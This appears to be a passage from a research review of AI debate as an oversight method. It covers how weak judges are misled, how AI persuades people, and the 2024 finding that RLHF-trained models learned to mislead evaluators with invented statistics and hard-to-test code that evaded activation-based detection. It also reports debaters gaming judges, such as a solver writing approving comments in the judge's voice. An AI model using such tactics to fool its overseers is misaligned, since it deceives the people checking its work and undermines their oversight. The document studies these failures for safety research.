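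Best-of-N can nevertheless reveal a judge's flaws if the judge is weak enough. In 2026, a team at the research group Arcadia Alignment used it to vary separately how strongly each side was optimised. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A judge model read each line of argument and then estimated the chance that the solution was correct. The researchers could use this pool to calculate what would happen if the solver presented its best of ten solutions against an ordinary critique, or if both sides presented their best.

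The debaters included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the judges were weaker open models, mainly Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 questions covered programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved at least occasionally but no more than 60% of the time. They measured whether the selected solution was correct, which matters more for training than whether the judge's verdict was correct.

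On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. On the grid puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The same amount of optimisation can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on how well the judge understands the task.

Adding a critic countered the over-fitting on programming and proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles, but on proofs it helped wrong solutions win. To check whether the extra text alone explained the gains, the researchers gave the solver an equal number of extra words to think with. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but on proofs the extra thinking helped more.

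Neither optimising the critic nor optimising the rebuttal made a significant difference to accuracy. An ordinary critique seemed to give most of the benefit. A follow-up comment on the post reports that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, whereas choosing the most damaging critique usually added little. In the DeepMind experiment, however, a critic that did not learn gave little or no protection. The results may differ because best-of-N treats each question separately, so the solver never learns a trick that works on every question and the critic never needs to adapt to one. Arcadia Alignment notes that the estimates became noisier as optimisation increased, so it could have missed a small benefit.

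One of its transcripts shows that a critique can win with unsound reasoning. The solver had guessed a formula for the expected number of steps in a random walk on a tree with several arms. For two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. One critique also calculated 6 and found no error, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. Another critique calculated 4 and claimed a counterexample, and the judge's figure fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful refutation. The true value is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach an end and then four more on average to reach the other. The judge was right to reject the formula, but did so because of a critique that was also wrong.

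The researchers identify another weakness in the debaters that acted as critics. To save money, the researchers gave their debaters no hidden space for reasoning, so a critic would often raise several supposed flaws and withdraw them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust the critic.

### Whether the critic has anything to add

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a way to predict which judges benefit from a critic. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which a model must work out a rule from examples of coloured grids. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. The critic read the solution and said whether it agreed. The researchers did not train the critic or require it to attack the solution.

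Judges were scored by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for simply approving everything. For wrong solutions, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that were justified, and recall is the share of wrong solutions that it rejected. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 averages this score with the corresponding score for correct solutions. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts all of them has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38, because its F1 is 0.76 for correct solutions and zero for wrong ones.

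The baseline was open consultancy, in which the solver defends its own solution and nobody replies. The table gives the gain from debate over this baseline in hundredths of macro-F1. For a sample of the judge's correct verdicts, the last column shows how often the judge worked something out for itself, first in consultancy and then in debate.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Solve rate, debater / judge | Gain from debate | Judge checks for itself |
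|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |

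Debate helped when the critic was clearly better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when shown the solution alone. In the three pairings where this was true, the judge's score with the critique came within 3 points of the critic's own. In the pairings where debate did not help, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. The capability gap did not predict the result by itself. It is about 9 percentage points in each of the top two rows, yet debate helped only the judge in the top row. With a simpler prompt, that judge's gain fell to 7.3 points but remained significant.

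The unsuccessful judges also checked less once a critic had spoken. They tended to summarise the critique as testimony, though they could have tested it. The critic's lack of advantage and the judge's failure to check always occurred together in the five pairings, so the researchers cannot tell which mattered more.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) adds three pairings on mathematics and describes the pattern as an ability floor. A judge above the floor can test what the critic says, while one below it repeats the arguments or makes elementary arithmetic mistakes when it tries to test them. The floor depends on the task. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the puzzles on its own and still benefited from debate, presumably because checking an objection about one square of a grid is much easier than finding the rule.

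Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight pairings, but the critic did not clearly help the judge in all five. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 with consultancy, 0.746 with debate, and 0.750 when it saw the solution with no speeches. Debate avoided the harm done by one-sided advocacy but was no better than showing the judge the solution alone.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 work through their disagreement step by step before the judge decides. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with the collaborative format, while the two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% better with debate. The proposed explanation is that a weak judge finds it easier to check an agreed line of reasoning than to decide between two sophisticated opponents. But two debaters who agree can also mislead such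 a judge.

A commenter on Elasky and colleagues' post, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly split. Debate could therefore score higher than consultancy, which encourages approval, without making the judge more discerning. The researchers replied that random verdicts with the same tendencies to approve would produce a macro-F1 difference of only about 0.01 on programming, whereas the observed difference was 0.14. Plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points in the three successful pairings from the table.

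The commenter also objected that the critic was not an adversary, which matters more for manipulation. In the successful Qwen pairing on programming, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Harder problems account for some of that drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was largely rubber-stamping the critic's opinion, despite the high rate of checking. A judge that follows a better-informed critic does well as long as the critic tries to be right, but this habit could become a weakness if the critic is trained to win.

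This may also explain why rebuttals added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments but helped on two of Arcadia Alignment's three tasks. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with a correct solution, but Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede, so a correct solution always faced an attack that needed an answer.

### When one debater outclasses the other

Debaters of equal skill can partly cancel each other's rhetoric, but this protection weakens when one is more skilled. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured the effect using 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each case, which suggested that competent lawyers could disagree about the outcome. Four models of different skill wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty judge set-ups, using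 various models, then decided the cases, each time reading arguments by two different debaters in random order.

The advocates' sides were assigned at random, so each advocate would win about half the time if the judge ignored the quality of advocacy. Stronger advocates won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. In the most uneven pairings, usually GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o, they won between 63% and over 90% of the time.

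Nobody scored the verdicts against a right answer, so these figures measure persuadability rather than error. The original courts had disagreed, and a judge who rules for the better argument in a difficult case may be doing what a judge should. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* quotes Suttle as saying that otherwise there would be no point in letting the parties argue. The researchers worry that whoever can afford the more powerful advocate would have a systematic advantage.

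For questions that have a right answer, the same win rates would limit the judge's accuracy. A debater with a persuasiveness of 90% must win at least 80% of the debates in which it defends a falsehood, so the judge is right at most 60% of the time. With a persuasiveness of 58%, the judge can be right up to 92% of the time, so a modest difference in skill may not reduce accuracy much.

Suttle and Lillis tested whether the advantage came from better legal points or better presentation. They had an advocate model argue against itself, giving one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, so content mattered, but its win rate ranged only from 51% to 68%. Two law graduates also compared arguments by different advocates. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did, but neither put GPT-4o last. They agreed with each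 other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their ratings are a weak standard for which arguments deserved to win.

A judge may also look hard to persuade because it cannot tell good arguments from bad ones. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average persuadability of the 20 set-ups, but it changed its verdict in 58% of trials when the researchers reversed the order of the parties. When it decided a case first and then saw a single argument for the other side, it switched in 82% of trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to judge much more independently. It changed its verdict in 11% of trials when the order was reversed and, with its larger reasoning budget, in 7% when it saw a single opposing argument after deciding.

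*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) reports a similar pattern outside the law. Six of seven judges ranked four debating models the same way, but the weakest judge, Mistral 7B, could not tell them apart. Training debaters against such a judge would mostly reward luck or any irrelevant feature the judge responded to. A low persuadability score is therefore reassuring only if the judge also gives the same verdict when the order of presentation changes.

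Debaters can be unevenly matched even in self-play, where both are copies of the same model. If manipulation works better in one role, such as that of a critic who speaks last, the mismatch can be as large as the one between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o.

### How far these gaps are from a much stronger debater

All of these gaps are small compared with the one that debate would eventually have to bridge. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are successive versions of the same model. OpenAI released GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 about a year and a half apart, but that gap was between two advocates rather than between an advocate and the judge. Most of Wang's judges were larger than the models they judged. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) relies on differences between language models to make its debaters stronger, and it describes the resulting knowledge gap as "quite small".

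The widest gap in solve rates, between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, is 50 percentage points, but it measures skill at puzzles and is weak evidence of how much better one model is at working out what will sway the other. Even with this gap, the judge could check the decisive claim, because an objection to a puzzle solution points to particular squares. A debater far stronger than its judge could steer the dispute towards claims that the judge cannot check.

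According to Elasky and colleagues, a 2025 study by Engels and others varied the gap systematically and found that debate succeeded more often than three other oversight games at the same difference in Elo rating, but that success declined in all four as the supervised system grew stronger. In Elasky and colleagues' own experiments, however, the pairings with the widest gaps gained as much from debate as any other. Both results could be true of the same judge, because a stronger critic can give a weaker judge more information, but the judge is also less able to notice when the critic is wrong.

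## How human judges are misled, by one persuader and in debates

Most of the judges in the training experiments were language models. People are harder to study because researchers cannot put them through thousands of training rounds to find where their judgement fails. The evidence about people comes partly from experiments in which a single persuader tries, unopposed, to change someone's mind, and partly from debates with human judges.

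### AI persuaders against human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

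The human side had a good deal of help. The 56 competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international tournament, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers had a median of about 10,000 career conversations behind them. AI still beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
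|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from a separate experiment, in which the AI did slightly better. For it, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims but were only 1.0 point more persuasive, a difference that could have been due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

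The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had spent several years raising money for. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

### More claims, faster

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. In the experiment with the coached debaters, some participants talked to an AI slowed to a debater's pace. It took 92 seconds to reply and wrote 55 words a message on average, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The slowed AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

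The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Slowing the AI also lowered participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned, by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well their partner understood them fell about half as much.

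The slowed AI differed in length, speed and number of claims at once, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered most. It also does not show how well an AI would do with emotional appeals, because Hackenburg and colleagues instructed it to persuade with information. They chose that instruction based on an earlier experiment that compared it with the alternatives.

In that experiment, 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*). The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. An instruction to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6, the most of any strategy. Two well-known techniques did worse than the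 basic instruction: moral reframing, which restates a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience. Tailoring the arguments to the participant's attitudes or background added only 0.4 points on average.

The instruction to supply facts also made the models' claims less accurate. Fact-checks rated 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o as accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The March version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The two versions were thought to be the same size but had different later training.

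One part of the 2025 study closely resembles best-of-N selection in debate. The researchers trained a model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind, then generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. With open models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. With leading commercial models, the persuasive gain averaged only 0.6 points. Best-of-N had made judges more accurate in the hidden-story debates, but the persuader in this study argued about a political issue with no opponent and no text to quote from.

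The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model pushed to make many claims probably runs out of accurate ones and starts adding inaccurate ones.

The most effective style of persuasion measured so far is making a large number of claims, and emotional appeals are much less effective. This finding applies to strategies that models can carry out when asked. A model that does deep canvassing badly when instructed to might do it well after being rewarded for it in training, but neither study tested this.

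### What a flood of claims does to a judge

Flooding someone with evidence is at least partly manipulation, if manipulation means influence that does not depend on whether a claim is true. In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasive effect. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied, which suggests they could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. They had about 23 seconds for each claim (37 claims in 14 minutes), including the time to write their own messages.

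Hackenburg and colleagues could not say why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign that the case is strong. Only the last is clearly a bias. In the other two cases, the listener is responding to the claims themselves, and the harm comes from being unable to check them.

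In a debate, an opponent can check the persuader's claims, but answering a claim usually takes longer than making it. The slowed AI made about one claim for every 30 words, so a debater with three speeches of 150 words could make 15 claims. If each rebuttal took 60 words, the opponent could answer seven of them and would have no room left for its own case. Making so many claims would be risky under the original rule that refuting a single point wins the debate, but most experiments have not used that rule. The word limits in those experiments may therefore have protected human judges from the AI's greatest advantage. The AI would still have been persuasive, because even the slowed version changed people's views as much as former champions did.

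### Attention outside experiments

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, doubts that results like these will carry over to ordinary life. The experiments pay people to talk to a chatbot. Outside them, he argues, it is hard to get someone's attention and even harder to change a view they already hold.

The follow-up to the 2026 study also suggests caution, because the effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants about the same issues again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the researchers offered a new bonus after about four and a half months, the effect on donations had also disappeared.

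These are good reasons to expect AI to have less effect in an election campaign, but they apply much less to a judge. A judge has agreed to read both sides to the end, so the debaters don't have to win the judge's attention, and the judge gives a verdict straight away, before any effect can fade. Paid participants in a persuasion experiment are in much the same position.

### Training on human approval

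In most of these studies, researchers took a model trained to be generally useful and asked it to persuade. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when a model is trained to win human approval and nobody asks it to mislead. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions from QuALITY, the reading test used in many debate experiments, and a coding model of similar size to solve programming problems. They asked people to grade 250 outputs per task from before and after training. The people grading QuALITY answers could read the passage, unlike the judges in hidden-story debates, but had only three minutes for a text of about 5,000 tokens. The programmers grading the code had ten minutes and could run it.

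The rewards came from substitutes for human evaluators. One was a model trained on the human verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected, and another was a model trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. In programming, a solution was rewarded if it passed two simple tests, because the evaluators mostly checked programs with simple tests of their own. This substitute's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

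After training, people approved of the models' outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. The evaluators also made more mistakes:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, from verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, from general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
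| Programming, from two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after training. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the task and reward, made more errors than before, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people. It was not due to less effort either, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after it.

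Before training, the reading model already invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, it invented statistics that looked authoritative, chose passages that seemed to support its answer and stopped contradicting itself partway through an argument. The coding model wrote tangled programs that were hard to follow, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and some incorrect programs passed every test an evaluator thought of. The model had learned what sort of test a person is likely to write, although it had never seen those tests.

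Debaters trained against a model of human judges, as Irving and colleagues proposed, would be in a similar position. The people who marked the outputs were in effect held-out judges, and the tactics worked on them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the model misled people far less often when it was wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible. The experiment had no opponent to point out that a statistic was invented, although the evaluators could already have looked for it in the passage and often didn't.

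The researchers also tried to detect the misleading outputs from the model's internal activations. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on this one. They suggest that deception that develops on its own may differ from deception that researchers train in. This result is a problem for Irving and colleagues' hope that a debater could find its opponent's lies by reading the opponent's activations, because a model that has only learned what wins approval may have no internal marker of lying.

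### Where judges of human debates went wrong

Michael and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of when an opponent helps the judge and when it doesn't. Their 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, took turns debating and judging questions about science-fiction stories hidden from the judge. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, which have only one persuader (*p* = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

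The researchers then read every session with human debaters in which the judge had chosen wrongly. An error could have more than one cause:

| Cause of the error | Share of wrong consultancies | Share of wrong debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
| Honest side left out important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest side | 20% | 38% |
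| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Honest side did not answer the other | 0% | 21% |
| Judge was swayed by rhetoric and style | 8% | 8% |

An opponent largely solves the problem of hidden evidence, which accounted for half of the errors in consultancy, but does much less to correct false intuitions. A dishonest debater who finds out what the judge already expects, perhaps from how people usually behave in such stories, can make the false answer feel natural. The honest debater then has to overcome that intuition as well as rebut the claim. The small model of evidence and prejudice represents this effect as *b*, the pull towards the lie. Rhetoric and style mattered far less. But the debate percentages describe only about two dozen wrong verdicts, with false intuitions playing a part in about seven and rhetoric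 in about two.

Some of the errors would have been easy to prevent by requiring another round, as Michael and colleagues suggest. Some judges stopped after one round, when they had read two opening statements and no replies, so neither side had had a chance to expose a lie. Others stopped immediately after changing their minds, before the other side could answer the argument that had just persuaded them. Judges also varied a great deal in accuracy. Each judge in the better half was right in at least 90% of the human debates they judged.

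Judges usually ruled against a debater they caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to. This sometimes backfired, when the dishonest side persuaded the judge that the honest side had lied and the judge punished the wrong debater. Judges were also overconfident when they felt most certain. When they were at least 95% confident after a human debate, they were right only 88% of the time.

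GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges in these experiments. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, but dishonest GPT-4 consultants did so only 13% of the time. Judges did worse when GPT-4 argued for the right answer than when it argued for the wrong one, perhaps because its lies were easy to spot and its honest arguments didn't fully remove their doubts. Newer models can out-persuade champion debaters, so their lies would probably be harder to spot.

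The researchers acknowledge that the high accuracy might also reflect the limits of their human debaters. The dishonest side may have a winning strategy that the student debaters did not find or gave up on too soon. Finding out requires putting more pressure on debaters to win, and the researchers expected this to need capable AI debaters.

### Judges who already have a view

The hidden stories gave debate another advantage, because judges had no prior beliefs about the plot of an unfamiliar story. In 91% of the debates, the judge began between 45% and 55% confident in each answer. On questions that matter outside an experiment, judges often have prior beliefs and may also know which answer the AI system prefers.

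In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of this second kind of knowledge. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who chatted freely with it were right only 69% of the time. Participants who were also shown a short argument for each answer, a debate of one turn, reached 73%, which was not reliably different from the model alone. Seeing both sides may have kept people from making the model's answers worse, but it did not help them improve on those answers.

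In the main study, 106 participants each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answers and checked them online rather than judging a debate. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up, but these gave no overall advantage. Recchia and colleagues report that participants in both groups became more confident in the model's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong.

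In debates between a solver and a critic, the judge always knows which side is the system's proposed answer. If the judge expects the system to be right most of the time, the critic has to overcome that expectation to persuade the judge. Deferring to the system can also look like good oversight. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others in which people working with a chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people working alone. On general-knowledge questions, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 human turns, against 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. The reanalysts suggest that participants may have answered what they knew and trusted the model on the rest. Harder questions could also explain the longer conversations, but if the reanalysts are right, the method stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

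*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) examines how judges' beliefs about the topic itself affect the outcome. The study used 121 claims about COVID-19 that scientific articles could settle, and recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical views. Overall, judges were 10% more accurate with two AI debaters than with a single AI consultant. The improvement was 15.2% for mainstream judges but only 4.7% for sceptical ones, who had more to correct. The same debaters and evidence can therefore produce quite different verdicts depending on who is judging, and an average over both groups conceals this.

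*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro and colleagues (2026), is the largest test of the same question, with 507 human judges. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. For each topic, about half of the judges held a correct general belief and half a false one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a specific claim like this in three turns of up to 100 words, with no hidden text to quote from.

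The share of judges who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (*p* = 0.028). With a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. Debate seems able to correct false beliefs that persist after hearing from a single consultant.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The judges in the debate group happened to start almost 10 percentage points lower than the others, so some of their improvement may be a return to the average. Debate is ahead by 9 points in the final verdicts alone, but the percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size in such groups. Even after the debate, judges were wrong on more than four questions in ten, compared with five if they had guessed. Human judges in the hidden-story debates did far better.

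The researchers also tested whether correcting a judge's belief would improve answers to related questions. A third group of judges watched a debate about one claim and then answered a question about another claim on the same topic, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as judges who answered the debated question, but this was not significantly better than guessing.

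Confident judges were right more often. After reading a debate on the question, 61.3% of all judges were right, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. Raising the threshold to 85% confidence hardly improved accuracy and left only 27.6% of the verdicts. A training system that ignored uncertain verdicts would therefore use more accurate ones, but about one in four would still be wrong. A debater that had learned to make judges feel certain could also exploit such a system more easily.

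The debaters in these experiments were capable, but none had been trained to exploit human judges by learning which arguments people fall for. Michael and colleagues used students who wanted a good score. Carro and colleagues only prompted their models and did not tell them what the judges believed, so a debater defending a false claim could not target a particular judge's misconception. The models had also learned to be truthful, and the researchers had to instruct them to stick to their assigned position in case they drifted towards agreement.

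### Model judges with and without beliefs

The 2026 experiment gave the same debates to language models. Without any instruction about what to believe, they responded in different ways:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
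| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B are statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, had known most of the answers before the debates but did no better than chance after two stronger models had argued in front of it. The contrast with people is less sharp than the paper's title suggests, though. Most of the models already knew the answers, so debate could correct few mistakes but could overturn many right answers. The human judges started below 50% and had more room to improve.

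To make the comparison fairer, the researchers wrote a correct or a false general belief into each model's instructions. Average accuracy across both kinds of belief rose from 50% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 54% to 61% for GPT-4o, and hardly changed for the other large models. When the belief was false, accuracy rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but fell from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2 and from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4. The last two models seem to have treated the debate as further support for that belief.

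It is hard to say whether that is prejudice or obedience. A model told that supersonic airliners never existed may be playing the part of someone who believes it, and playing it well would include resisting the evidence. Such role-play worked better in the COVID-19 study. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that model judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for model judges without a persona. Because these results differ so much, a model that imitates a biased person is a doubtful guide to how a biased person would judge.

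### Several judges instead of one

If judges have different weaknesses, a group of them might be harder to mislead than any one member. Carro and colleagues tested this by combining the verdicts of human judges who had read the same debates. When a majority vote decided, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When confident judges' votes counted for more, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy for any human arrangement in the study. These gains of about 19 percentage points are only slightly larger than the 16 points for single judges, and they are not independent evidence because they come from a reanalysis of the same data.

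Discussing the debate with each other did not make judges more accurate. Groups of two to four judges talked for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy had risen from 52% before the debate to 63% after it, though this gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. After the discussion, it was 62%. In another setup, each person discussed the question with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy was 54% after the debate and 57% after the discussion, which was also not a reliable change.

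Discussion could make model judges less accurate. The researchers put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 together, gave two of them one belief and the third the opposite belief, and required them to agree. Accuracy fell from 49% to 44% after discussion. The judge in the minority changed its answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for a judge in the majority. Accuracy fell most, from 93% to 82%, on panels where two judges held the correct belief, because the third sometimes talked them out of it.

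When the researchers did not require agreement, judges in the minority still changed their answers more often than those in the majority. In panels of three copies of the same model, 26% of minority judges with the correct belief abandoned it, while 18% of those with the false belief switched to the right answer, even though the correct judges had started out more confident. Carro and colleagues see this as a possible challenge to the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but they say the models may simply have held the false beliefs in their instructions more firmly than the true ones.

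Panels of seven identical models were no more accurate than panels of three under any of the voting or discussion rules, as one would expect if every member shares the same systematic errors. In panels of seven drawn from five different models, with different invented personalities, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, while in panels of seven identical models accuracy fell from 51% to 48%. The mixed panels were also more accurate before discussion, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the different models from that of the personalities. But the direction of persuasion had reversed. In the mixed panels of seven, 28% of minority judges with a false belief switched to the right answer, and only 11% of those with the correct belief gave it up.

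## What present experiments can and cannot show about much stronger debaters

Nobody can yet test a judge against debaters far more persuasive than any existing person or model. Researchers imitate the situation by hiding from the judge a text that the debaters can read, or by choosing a small model as judge. Hiding a text doesn't make the debaters any better at finding the judge's weak points. Using a small judge does widen the gap, but the judge may fail because it cannot follow the argument, which is different from a capable judge who follows the argument and still reaches the wrong verdict.

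Experimenters also need to know the right answer to tell whether a persuaded judge was misled. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, point out that debate is for questions with no other source of truth, since developers could otherwise train on the answers directly. The questions available for testing may therefore be the ones where manipulation is hardest. Kenton and colleagues, who trained their debaters on competition mathematics, warn that on subjective questions a judge may find it much harder to tell flattering or plausible arguments from sound ones.

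### What a model judge leaves out

Model judges share some human biases, such as the preference for length, but they don't get tired, even after thousands of transcripts. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the Alignment Project's research agenda, raises the problem that people who audit AI systems will struggle to stay alert for rare failures if nearly everything they see is fine. A model also has no job to lose and no friends to protect, so threats, promises and appeals to loyalty may affect it less. It might still react as the people in its training data would, but not necessarily as strongly.

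Experiments with model judges can also overstate how often debaters would fool people. The DeepMind solver won votes by writing approving comments in the judge's voice, which many people would have just found odd. The rate at which debaters fool a model judge is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the rate at which they would fool people.

### Arguing with and against their own beliefs

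Today's debaters are also imperfect stand-ins for much stronger ones, because their honesty training may make them argue badly for claims they do not believe. If so, part of the true side's advantage comes from habits that further training to win could remove. The DeepMind critic lost one such habit within a single run, when it stopped conceding after concessions lost it votes.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied how debaters' beliefs affect debates on questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers asked each model every question five times and took its most frequent answer as its belief. Of the original 300 questions, they kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer when they reworded the question.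 Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, judged the debates.

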